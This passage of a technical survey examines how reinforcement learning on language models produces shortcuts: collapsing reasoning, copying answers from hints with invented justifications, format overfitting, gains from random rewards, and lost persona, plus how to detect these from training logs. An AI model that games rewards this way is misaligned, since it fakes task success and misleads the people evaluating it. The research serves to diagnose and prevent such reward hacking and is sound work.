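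Without the length term, the rubric reward had the opposite problem. Each additional criterion encouraged longer responses, and their length increased more and more erratically until it grew out of control. The length term subtracts about 0.06 from the reward for every 100 tokens. Meeting a criterion with a fifth of the total weight adds 0.1, which offsets the penalty for about 170 tokens. With both terms, length stayed within a narrow band throughout training.

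The remedy seems better suited to preventing a collapse than to reversing one. If all eight completions are bare guesses and fail every criterion, the method discards all the criteria and gives each completion the same rubric reward. The length term still favours the shortest completion. This follows from the published algorithm, but Yu and colleagues did not test the method on a collapsed model.

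They measured accuracy on three benchmarks that were not part of the training data. MMAU has 1,000 multiple-choice questions on speech, environmental sound and music, MMAR has 1,000 questions on recordings from real-world videos, and MMSU has 5,000 questions on spoken language.

| Training of the 7B model | Response length | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 65.20% | 56.70% | 60.57% |
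| Answer and format reward only | Fell to near zero | 75.20% | 62.20% | 63.14% |
| With fixed criteria | Not reported | 76.20% | 63.60% | 65.44% |
| With evolving criteria | Grew without settling | 77.20% | 64.60% | 65.22% |
| With evolving criteria and length penalty | Stable | 78.00% | 65.80% | 65.86% |

The model that had almost stopped reasoning still scored higher than the model before training, by 10.0 points on MMAU, 5.5 on MMAR and 2.6 on MMSU, so what it learned carried over to new recordings. It may have become better at recognizing sounds, which doesn't necessarily require written steps, or better at picking the likely option in a multiple-choice question. A test with the sound removed could help distinguish these explanations, but the published results do not include one.

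The full method adds another 2.8, 3.6 and 2.7 points. If the scores are independent, the first two gaps are less than two standard errors, while the gap on MMSU, a larger benchmark, is almost three standard errors. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers chose the weights of the rubric and length terms by comparing scores on these same benchmarks. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method improved on the plain reward by 0.9 points on MMAU, 1.0 on MMAR and 2.2 on MMSU.

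It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from writing out more reasoning. MMSU divides its questions into perception and reasoning. The full method raised the untrained model's perception score from 42.50% to 52.75%, but its reasoning score only from 79.83% to 80.45%. Yu and colleagues take the perception gain as a sign that the criteria taught the model to attend to the recording. When they used a weaker judge, GPT-audio-1.5, performance fell below that of the plain reward, which they attribute to imprecise criteria with too little basis in the sound. The run in which length exploded scored within 1.2 points of the full method on every benchmark, so length alone seems to have mattered less than what the judge rewarded.

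### Prompts that contain the answer

The source of the shortcut in the audio experiment is uncertain. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) put a shortcut into the prompt. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so developers sometimes show it part of a reference solution during training. The researchers tested what happens when the model always gets the complete solution.

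When a hint gives the answer, copying it is almost certain to earn the reward, and working through the problem can at best do equally well. In the experiment, with models that answer questions about images, training reward rose quickly, but it measured how well the model could use the hint, which it would not have later. The model did poorly on validation problems without the hint. Early in training, it wrote only a few tokens per response. Training was also less stable, with large early spikes in the size of the updates.

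A simulation in the same paper shows the dependence on the hint more clearly. Each artificial problem is a short series of decisions followed by an answer. Hard problems include four decisions where the starting policy doesn't favor the correct choice. The same kinds of decision recur across problems, so what the policy learns on one problem can transfer to others. After three epochs, unguided GRPO scored 99.1% on easy test problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A policy that always trained with the full solution learned to use the answer in it. Without the solution, its accuracy was 1%, the level of chance.

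Phan and colleagues propose an alternative, RGPO, which gives the model parts of the solution as temporary hints. In the first epoch, the model gets no hints. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the next epoch reveals one more segment of the solution, and if any attempt succeeds, the next epoch hides one. The model always attempts the problem without the hint as well, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses only those attempts. A response written with the hint enters the training data only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt. The model then learns to produce that response from the original prompt, without the hint, so it can't come to depend on hints.

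In the simulation, RGPO reached 99.5% on hard test problems, although it accepted an average of only 7.4 guided responses per run. With a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, it averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks and 32.2% on three others, compared with 19.7% and 28.3% for GRPO. None of these evaluations included hints.

RGPO still checks only the outcome. A guided response that copies the answer and invents a justification would pass as easily as a sound derivation. One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. The model's first attempt reaches 36 through an irrelevant discussion of perfect numbers, and scores zero because the answer is not in the required box. The revised response puts 36 in the box and correctly counts its nine factors. It receives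 full marks, even though it keeps part of the irrelevant discussion and never rules out 4, 9, 16 or 25. RGPO's safeguards against copying are to give only partial hints at first and to remove hints once the model succeeds on its own.

### Medical questions

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a much milder case in *Clinical-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset. They first trained one version on about 5,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which made its responses long and exhaustive. They then used GRPO on about 5,000 other questions, with a reward for the answer and a general thinking format. This made the responses much shorter, and Gu and colleagues say it often removed necessary intermediate steps.

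The main example concerns a 77-year-old woman with signs of lymphoma who received radiation and chemotherapy for breast cancer in her sixties. The task is to identify the responsible risk factor, and the options include both "previous radiation therapy" and "previous breast cancer". The treatment is the cause, and the breast cancer was only the reason for it. After GRPO, the model's reasoning describes radiation as a big risk factor and covers the other options, but ends by choosing "previous breast cancer".

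The model confused two related facts after writing out some reasoning. The link between the disease and the second cancer is the kind of association a model could use instead of causal reasoning, which is presumably why the question writers offered it as an option. But one selected case can't show that the shortening caused the mistake.

Gu and colleagues also had other language models count features of the reasoning, such as intermediate goals and checks of the answer, and the results were mixed. In the version without the DeepSeek-R1 traces, GRPO raised the average number of goals on MedQA from 2.93 to 3.48 and the number of checks from 0.78 to 0.92. On the MedMCQA benchmark, goals fell from 2.04 to 1.88 and checks barely changed. Unsupported claims became more common on all three benchmarks, rising from 0.69 to 1.21 per response on MedQA. Accuracy still improved, from 41.95% to 50.35%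 on MedQA and from 46.78% to 49.87% on MedMCQA.

The researchers' own method, CRPO, gives ten points for a correct answer and up to two for other properties. A response gets one point for separating an intuitive and an analytical stage from the conclusion, half a point if the conclusion refers back to them, and up to half a point for staying on task and in one language. As in AudioRubrics, these extra points decide between completions that are equally correct. Responses were longer than after GRPO training but shorter than before it. Without the DeepSeek-R1 traces, accuracy was 52.41% on MedQA and 55.13% on MedMCQA. Most of the extra points are for structure, so they could also reward reasoning that only looks orderly.

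### Programs that have to work

Programming offers a useful contrast, because a model can hardly guess a working program. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 competitive programming problems. One run used GRPO and checked the programs against tests. Four others replaced the tests with different measures of the model's own certainty:

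- how far its predictions for the next token were from treating all tokens as equally likely
- how low the entropy of those predictions was
- how probable the model found the tokens it actually wrote
- how far the most probable token was ahead of the second

Each measure is an average over the response, so none of them rewards brevity directly. But high certainty is apparently easier to achieve in a short response, however hard the problem is. A likely reason is that working through a hard problem involves many points where several continuations are plausible, and each such point lowers the average.

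Responses in the four certainty runs shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. When the model was trained with tests of its programs, its responses were still about 5,300 tokens long at step 100, and its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, was 15.4%. The best certainty run reached 16.6% at step 30 and then declined. The worst fell to 9.3% by step 200.

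The paper's additional experiments complicate the account of the certainty runs. With the same default of 16 completions per problem, three of the four measures ended with almost no variety and responses of around 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. The researchers treat this as another form of collapse, but these lengths don't match the ones they give for step 100. With 8 or 12 completions, the same three measures did lead to short responses, of roughly 950 to 1,400 tokens. The results for tested programs were more consistent: the model kept writing 5,300 to 5,800 tokens with 8, 12 or 16 completions.

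GRPO also shortened the responses, since it started from the same model as the certainty runs. When Jin and colleagues made three passes over each batch instead of one and adjusted the clipping, response length fell further, to about 3,600 tokens, while accuracy rose to 17.7%. A reward that depends on working programs evidently allows responses to get much shorter, but in these runs it did not lead the model to stop reasoning.

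GRPO could also undo some of the damage in models that had already trained on certainty for 105 steps. After another 40 steps with GRPO, the model that had trained on low entropy reached 14.8% accuracy, almost as high as a model trained with GRPO from the start. The model that had trained on the gap between the top two tokens slowly began to write more again and reached 14.2%. The other two models did worse, and accuracy in one of them was falling again by the end.

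### Which tasks invite the collapse

These experiments differ in their models, data and starting lengths, so comparing them can only suggest which features of a task matter. The number of possible answers is an obvious candidate. If a model guesses blindly among four options, at least one guess will be right in 90% of groups of eight. For a problem from the AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, this happens in only 0.8% of groups. Direct answers to multiple-choice questions are therefore rewarded regularly, so the model keeps producing them while it learns to answer more accurately. Direct answers to competition problems are almost never rewarded unless the model has seen the problem before.

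Having few answer options is probably not enough on its own to make a model stop reasoning. Reasoning that works beats blind guessing, and the medical model kept some of its reasoning even though it also faced multiple-choice questions. The options must also be easy to narrow down. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model must identify where a recording takes place, and the choices are "aquatic", "at sea", "field" and "woods". A model that detects only the absence of water can rule out two of them and will be right half the time by guessing between the others. To do better, it has to tell a field from a wood by the sound of footsteps and birds, and longer reasoning helps only if the model can detect the difference.

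Whether a question requires its input also matters. If the wording of a question makes one option more likely, the model can earn reward without using the recording, the image or the patient's history. The audio questions may be prone to this because they were written for videos. Some may depend on something visible, so a model given only the soundtrack would have to rely on the wording. Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

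A model that uses the input may still not need to write out its reasoning. It can recognise a dog's bark in its internal processing before it produces the first token, whereas written intermediate steps make a program or a long calculation easier. The same drop in length could therefore mean either that the model ignores the recording or that it recognises the sound well enough to answer at once. Researchers could test the effect of the answer options by training one model twice on the same questions, once with the options and once with free answers, and comparing the lengths. None of these four studies did this.

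## How a model fits the format instead of the task

A model trained on final answers usually learns the answer layout before it learns much about the task. Putting the answer where the checking program looks for it raises the average reward on every question the model can sometimes answer, while a lucky guess earns reward on only one. Learning the layout is often useful, since an answer the program can't find has little practical use, but it can also turn into format overfitting.

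### Why layout comes first

Layout varies within a group from the start. A model that has read many solutions will box some answers and state others in a sentence, even for the same prompt, so GRPO can compare the two layouts immediately. A new way of solving the problem may never appear in eight attempts. The required layout is also the same for all prompts, so an update that makes the box more likely on an algebra problem makes it more likely on a geometry problem too, while the steps that solve one may be useless for the other. Finally, the required layout is rewarded immediately, either through a format reward or because the parser, the program that extracts the final answer, finds nothing in other layouts.

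Suppose that a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its completions but uses the required box in only half of them, regardless of whether the answer is right. Its average outcome reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it learns to use the box every time, the average doubles to 0.60 without one additional correct answer. The earlier formula for the pressure towards direct answers also gives the pressure towards boxed ones. With $f$ for the share of boxed completions and $c$ for the share of right answers, it becomes

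$$T=N\,f(1-f)\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{fc(1-fc)}}$$

For a group of eight, $T$ is about 2.6, compared with 0.06 for direct answers that were right two percentage points more often than reasoned ones. $T$ falls to about 0.5 once 95% of completions use the box, and to zero when all of them do. The model learns the layout quickly, and the layout then stops affecting the updates.

Training may improve a model's formatting much more than its performance on the task. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to set the power output of generators so that an electricity grid stays within its physical limits. A response earned 0.5 for being valid JSON, a standard data format, and up to 1 for the share of constraints it satisfied. Training made more responses valid, but the share of satisfied constraints mostly stayed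 between 55% and 60%.

That average combines easy constraints with hard ones. The models already met nearly all the generator and voltage limits, and failed mainly on the power-flow equations, which require calculation. On a 14-node grid, training lowered the share of nodes that satisfied these equations from 3.9% to 1.4% in a Llama-based model. On a 30-node grid, training raised the share from 10.6% to 24.6% in the same kind of model, which reached 17.8% when the researchers disconnected a line. So on the 30-node grid, the model learned something about the task as well as the format.

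### Training on format alone

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained several models on mathematics with GRPO. One reward checked whether the answer was correct, and another checked only whether the response had the right mathematical format. For about the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved equally fast with either reward, and those steps produced over 85% of the total gain. After that, the model rewarded for format alone barely improved, while the one rewarded for correct answers kept improving.

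The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on three mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for format only | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
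| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

These averages are coarse because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. A single extra solution adds 1.1 points to the average, which is most of the gap between the two rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gaps for the Llama and Mathstral models are much larger, so the correct answers clearly contributed something there.

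Xin and colleagues conclude that the models already had the necessary skill and that training only brought it out. They sampled 64 responses to each problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct response. On MATH500, the 7B model's share was 94.0% before training, 94.0% after training on format and 94.4% after training on correct answers. On AIME 2024, the figures were 63.3%, 66.7% and 73.3%. The model could therefore reach most of the answers before training, though not reliably on the first attempt.

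A more sceptical explanation is that the benchmark partly measured how answers were formatted. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several papers on reinforcement learning with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that the reported starting accuracies were too low, which makes the gains from training look larger. If the parser misses a correct answer before training and finds it afterwards, the score rises even if the answer hasn't changed.

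Another evaluation by Xin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this effect. On MATH500, training with the format reward raised the share of properly formatted responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Assuming that only properly formatted responses could be marked correct, the untrained model got 70.7% of those right. At the same rate, the trained model would have an accuracy of 68.1%, so better formatting would account for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. For the model trained on correct answers, the same estimate is 5.4 of 12.3 points.

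The untrained 7B model's score on MATH-500 depends on how it is tested. It scored 50.8% instead of 61.7% in the main comparison, where it always chose the most probable next token. Prompts matter just as much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the same untrained model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt, close to the 21.8 points gained from the format reward in the main comparison.

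Both explanations imply that the first 15 steps taught the model little mathematics, but they differ on whether those steps changed what the model could do for a user. Format training also raised the 7B model's score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, from 52.4% to 62.2%. A habit of boxing mathematical answers can't directly explain that gain. The model may have learned to finish cleanly instead of rambling. Responses got shorter over the first 30 steps under every reward, so a drop in length this early may reflect only tidier output.

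### A perfect format score with almost no correct answers

Rewarding only the format of a response can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. A small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step work with the final answer inside a pair of tags, and the only reward was for using the tags. The share of responses that used them rose from 0.438 to 0.968 in 20 steps and reached 1.000 by step 60. Accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 in the first 20 steps and to 0.025 by step 100.

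This reward gives the same score to a response with sound arithmetic and a response with none, as long as both have the tags. Updates to the model's parameters can therefore make its arithmetic worse without lowering the reward. Once every response has the tags, all the advantages are zero, so training can't restore the arithmetic. Adding a reward for the answer prevented this decline. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, use of the tags rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325.

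The experiment included an audit of three simple parsers. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 500 responses and identified the final answer in each. By its reading, 140 of them, or 28.0%, were correct. The parsers gave very different figures for the same responses:

| Parser | What it counts as correct | Accuracy it reports | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
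| Lenient | The right number anywhere in the response | 38.4% | 5 | 57 |
| Last number | The right number at the end of the response | 26.6% | 12 | 5 |
| Strict tag | The right number inside the requested tags | 9.2% | 96 | 2 |

The strict parser missed more than two thirds of the correct answers because they were outside the tags. When this parser supplied the reward in another run, accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270 by the strict measure but only from 0.265 to 0.282 by the last-number measure. Use of the tags more than doubled during that run, so most of the apparent progress came from the model putting more of its answers inside them.

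Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the large drop in accuracy in the format-only run, but the experiment can't show how common such a collapse is because it used one very small model and one random seed. The audit's judge agreed with a human on 48 of 50 responses, which is a small check. The audited responses also seem to have come from the model before training, so the last-number parser may be less reliable on the strange outputs of a collapsed model. The comparison of parsers as rewards is weaker still, because its final test had only 50 problems. The last-number reward gave the lowest accuracy, 32% against 46% for the untrained model, a difference of seven problems.

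Comparing the two experiments doesn't show why the format reward helped Xin and colleagues' models, because the experiments differ in model size, data and the definition of good format. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit from the reward when the starting model is weak at the task.

### One template displaces the others

A model can settle on one layout even when the parser accepts several. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* with models they trained from scratch, so they knew every kind of solution the models had seen. The training text included worked solutions from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, which use two recognisably different styles of code, and from OpenMathInstruct2, which uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K problems with PPO and a reward for the correct answer.

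Within one pass over the problems, a model with 150 million parameters was writing almost all its solutions in TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose most during this switch. Even small habits became uniform, such as the type of quotation mark around the comment that restates the problem. Variety had some value, though. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training, but it stayed stable with a stronger KL penalty, which preserved some solutions in ordinary language.

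Models usually converged on the style that was most accurate at the start, but not always. In one pair of experiments, both models started with a similar mix of styles, in which OpenMathInstruct1 was more common and TinyGSM was more accurate. One model converged on TinyGSM. The other, which had seen twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, converged on that style, and its accuracy fell. A model with a billion parameters converged on ordinary language, although that was initially its rarest style and TinyGSM was its most accurate. Starting accuracy and frequency are therefore not enough to predict which style a model will converge on. How quickly it improves within each style probably matters too.

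A model can converge on one template without overfitting to the format. After training on GSM8K, the billion-parameter models also did better on the harder MATH-500 problems. Accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for a model previously trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, and from 4.8% to 9.6% for one previously trained only on TinyGSM. First-attempt accuracy on recent AIME problems hardly changed. The models learned something besides the template that helped on new problems, mostly when they had previously been trained on solutions to similar ones.

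### Rewards that carry no information

If training mainly amplifies habits a model already has, it might not need informative rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on the true answers. The share of responses in which the model wrote program code as part of its reasoning, without running it, also rose from 65% to more than 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

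Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, since random rewards favour no response over any other and the expected update should otherwise be zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 0.1 reaches this bound at 0.12, while one that starts at 0.9 never does, because its bound would be 1.08. Over many random updates, clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, in this case reasoning in code.

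Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the expected reward more faithfully than PPO and GRPO do, and accuracy stayed flat. Under PPO and GRPO, accuracy changed considerably, and with GRPO it rose for one random seed and fell for another. They also tested a simple problem without a language model, in which two choices had equal average value. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, while a basic policy-gradient method did not. Gains from random rewards in a single run are therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned.

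Other researchers dispute the clipping account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's output and does not provide a useful learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists the strength of the starting model and contamination of the benchmark as competing explanations, and leaves the question open. It also reports that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

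Contamination means the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

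Results from other model families don't fully fit any of these explanations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual. The model almost never reasoned in code on either task, before or after training, so reasoning in code can't explain its gains.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains in an OLMo 2 model too, depending on how far its original training had progressed. The study compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly after the switch to a more selective, task-focused mixture of text. Both trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination of learner and response source. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one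 gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test answers are an unlikely cause of the gains. Because both learners trained on the same responses, response quality can't explain the difference between them.

In another experiment, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the surrounding instruction, which asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, though that was the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

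During this training, the model had no problem to solve and no information about which answers were right. It could only practise responding to the instruction, including its request for reasoning and its answer layout. Mao and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model had an ability it had not been using. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better use of arithmetic the model already knew and how much came from better placement of the answer.

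### Losing style and character

The preference for one way of writing extends beyond answer boxes and code. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to play fictional characters. The reward depended on the focus the model stated in its reasoning and on how much its reply overlapped with a reference reply. The average score on CharacterBench, a role-playing benchmark, rose from 3.701 to 3.829, but the score for keeping to the character's attributes fell from 4.556 to 4.194. With Dr. GRPO, the attribute score fell to 3.681.

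Tang and colleagues attribute generic-sounding replies to the comparison within each group. If every reply answers sensibly but none sounds like the character, the most sensible one still gets a positive advantage, and the model learns to sound generic. Their method, CRPO, scores style separately and compares it with the model's past performance for that character. It also adds one reply written without the character description to each group, as an example of what to avoid. The attribute score rose to 4.994, compared with 4.294 without the separate style score. Leaving out the generic reply didn't change the attribute score but lowered the overall average.

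Even ordinary algorithms do not always cause this loss. Standard PPO raised the attribute score to 4.844. Plain GRPO raised one of the benchmark's two scores for behaving in character from 3.819 to 4.094 and lowered the other from 3.692 to 3.617. One falling score does not show that task rewards erase character altogether.

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies personas, which are instructions such as "You are a carpenter" that a user places before a task. A persona should ideally make no difference to how well a model does mathematics. The paper measures stability by dividing a model's accuracy under the worst of 16 personas by its accuracy under the best. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward for correct answers raised this ratio on MATH500 from 0.619 to 0.675. But on PersonaGym, a test of role-play, the model's score for staying in character fell from 3.19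 to 3.06.

They explain both results with a simplified model in which the response has a style $s$ and the reward depends only on the answer to the problem $x$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal outcome of training multiplies the probability of each style by a factor proportional to

$$1+\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)\,\mu(s,x)$$

where $\mu(s,x)$ is the probability that the original model solves the problem in that style. If one style succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, a very small $\beta$ makes the first up to twice as likely relative to the second as it was before. A childlike voice that leads to more mistakes loses ground, even though nobody intended to penalise it.

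The formula predicts that the mix of styles will shift without all but one disappearing. Two styles that work equally well would keep their original proportions. Zhao and colleagues' models concentrated on one style much more than the formula predicts, so real training apparently also tends to favor whichever style is ahead.

Oh and colleagues also varied the personas during training, still with a reward for the answer alone. Stability on MATH500 rose to 0.818 and the role-play score to 3.41, both better than before training. The model had to solve problems under many different instructions, so success was less tied to one way of speaking. On easy programming problems, training without personas reduced stability from 0.741 to 0.721, while training with them raised it to 0.767. A model that becomes insensitive to personas in mathematics may still be sensitive to them in another kind of task.

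### Testing whether the gain depends on the format

To find out how much of a gain is format overfitting, a researcher can change the format and see how much of the gain survives. The untrained model has to take the same test, because some formats are harder for any model. With $a_1$ for the accuracy of the trained model and $a_0$ for that of the untrained one, the part of the gain that depends on the original format is

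$$F=\big[a_1(\text{old})-a_1(\text{new})\big]-\big[a_0(\text{old})-a_0(\text{new})\big]$$

Suppose the trained model drops from 70% to 55% under the new format and the untrained model drops from 40% to 37%. Then $F$ is 15 − 3 = 12 points, so 12 of the original 30 points of improvement depended on the format.

The easiest change to make is a new parser, because it requires no new responses. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) used three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics to compare four publicly released 7-billion-parameter models, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the models they started from. The average gain was 22.5 points with parsers from public code, but only 4.0 points when the same responses were scored with a parser that accepted any clearly stated answer, in a box or in the text. The format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain.

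The box explains most of the difference. Among responses with a readable answer, the untrained models used a box in 26.6% and the trained models in 58.3%. A more flexible parser therefore raises the untrained models' scores more than the trained models'. Testing only the trained models would have shown no drop, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The format's share of the gain was still 77% when language models read the answers without knowing which model had written them, and 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box. But Lyu found almost no format gain in a 32-billion-parameter model trained by a different method. The format gain was also small on MATH-500 and GSM8K with parsers that read only the box, because both trained and untrained models already boxed nearly all their answers. The 82% figure is therefore specific to the models, benchmarks and parsers used to measure it.

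To test whether a model's reasoning depends on the familiar layout, the researcher has to generate new responses with a different prompt template and different answer tags, and state the new requirements clearly in the prompt. Rescoring the old responses with a new parser only recovers answers that the old parser missed. For the new responses, a parser that accepts both the old and the new tags can separate two kinds of failure. If the trained model solves the problem but still uses its old box, it has become worse at following the layout instruction. If its accuracy under this parser falls more than the untrained model's, some of its problem-solving was tied to the template. Several templates are better than one because a single new prompt may happen to suit one of the two models.

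## How shortcut reasoning is detected

Developers usually test a model on new templates after training, because the test requires fresh responses from both the trained and the untrained model. During a run, the easiest signals to monitor are completion length and training accuracy, which the training software already computes. Neither is enough to identify a shortcut, but considering them alongside accuracy on held-out tasks narrows down the possible explanations. Tests on the reasoning trace take more work but can find shortcuts that leave its length unchanged.

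### What a training run logs

Hugging Face's library logs the mean, minimum and maximum completion length, the share of completions cut off by the length limit, and the mean length of those that ended on their own. It also logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function and the mean of the total reward. It logs the KL divergence from the reference model only if the developer has turned on the KL penalty.

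Separate figures for each reward show whether a rising total comes from more correct answers or only from better layout. The library does not log separate lengths for correct and wrong completions, so the developer has to compute them. Measuring held-out accuracy also takes extra work, because someone has to choose a test set and run the model on it at intervals.

### Reading length and accuracy together

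The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of changes. Other causes can produce the same pattern, so the table is a guide to what to check next.

| Completion length | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Up | Compression: the model has dropped text it did not need |
| Down | Up | Flat or down | A shortcut, or format overfitting |
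| Down | Down | Down | Collapse: the model has dropped reasoning it needed |
| Flat or up | Up | Flat or down | A shortcut behind a full-length trace, or memorised training problems |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Padding |

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give examples of both compression and collapse in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. They rewarded models for correct answers within a target length. Qwen3-0.6B's average response to AIME 2025 problems fell from 14,900 tokens to 8,900, while its accuracy over eight attempts per problem rose from 13.3% to 24.6%. But when they trained another model only on problems it had solved in half its attempts or fewer, its responses abruptly became shorter and its scores on other mathematics benchmarks dropped. They attribute this collapse to a shortage of correct answers to learn from.

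Training and test accuracy can also diverge without any collapse. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with hidden hints and on multiple-choice logic questions. Training accuracy rose steeply on both, while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated.

In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a model on multiple-choice questions and tests it every 100 steps on questions from another source that have no answer options.

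| Step (invented run) | Mean length, in tokens | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660 | 40% | 38% |
| 100 | 510 | 65% | 55% |
| 200 | 150 | 85% | 54% |
| 300 | 40 | 60% | 31% |

The first 100 steps look like compression, because length falls while training and held-out accuracy both rise. Over the next 100 steps, training accuracy rises 20 points but held-out accuracy does not rise, which suggests a shortcut. By step 300, length and both accuracies have fallen, as in a collapse. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have kept the checkpoint from step 200, although the one from step 100 does as well on held-out questions and probably reasons more.

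Held-out questions can reveal a shortcut learned in training only if the same shortcut doesn't work on them. In the audio experiment described earlier, accuracy rose on three held-out benchmarks while the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Under the table's criteria, this counts as compression, but if the new questions also had options that were easy to narrow down, the model could have been guessing from the options, as it had learned to do in training.

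The length limit used in testing also affects the result. Wu and colleagues compared several rewards for short answers. The one that pushed hardest for brevity did best when the test allowed only 2,000 tokens, but with 32,000 tokens it led to what they call reasoning collapse. They recommend testing at several limits between these two. When the model is tested also matters, because length tends to fall first and accuracy may recover later. Under another reward, accuracy at the 32,000-token limit dropped and then recovered, so a single early test could have made a temporary dip look like a collapse.

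Neither a rise nor a fall in entropy is a reliable warning sign. Entropy rose sharply when Wu and colleagues trained on hard problems alone, but it fell in the earlier experiment with a 4,000-token limit, in which accuracy also eventually declined. It also fell at the start of Wu and colleagues' successful runs.

### What distorts the averages

Mean length depends on how many completions are correct. In the invented run, correct completions could average 300 tokens and wrong ones 900 at both step 0 and step 100. With accuracy at 40%, the mean is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 900 = 660 tokens. At 65%, it is 510. The mean falls even though neither kind of completion has become shorter, so the apparent compression may only reflect the higher accuracy.

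A change in the mix of training problems can also produce the same pattern as shortcut reasoning, even if the model has not changed. Suppose easy problems take 200 tokens and the model gets 90% of them right, while hard ones take 1,000 tokens and it gets 30% right. A batch with equal numbers of each averages 600 tokens and 60% accuracy, while a batch with three easy problems for every hard one averages 400 tokens and 75%. Moving from the first mix to the second reduces average length and raises training accuracy, while held-out accuracy stays the same.

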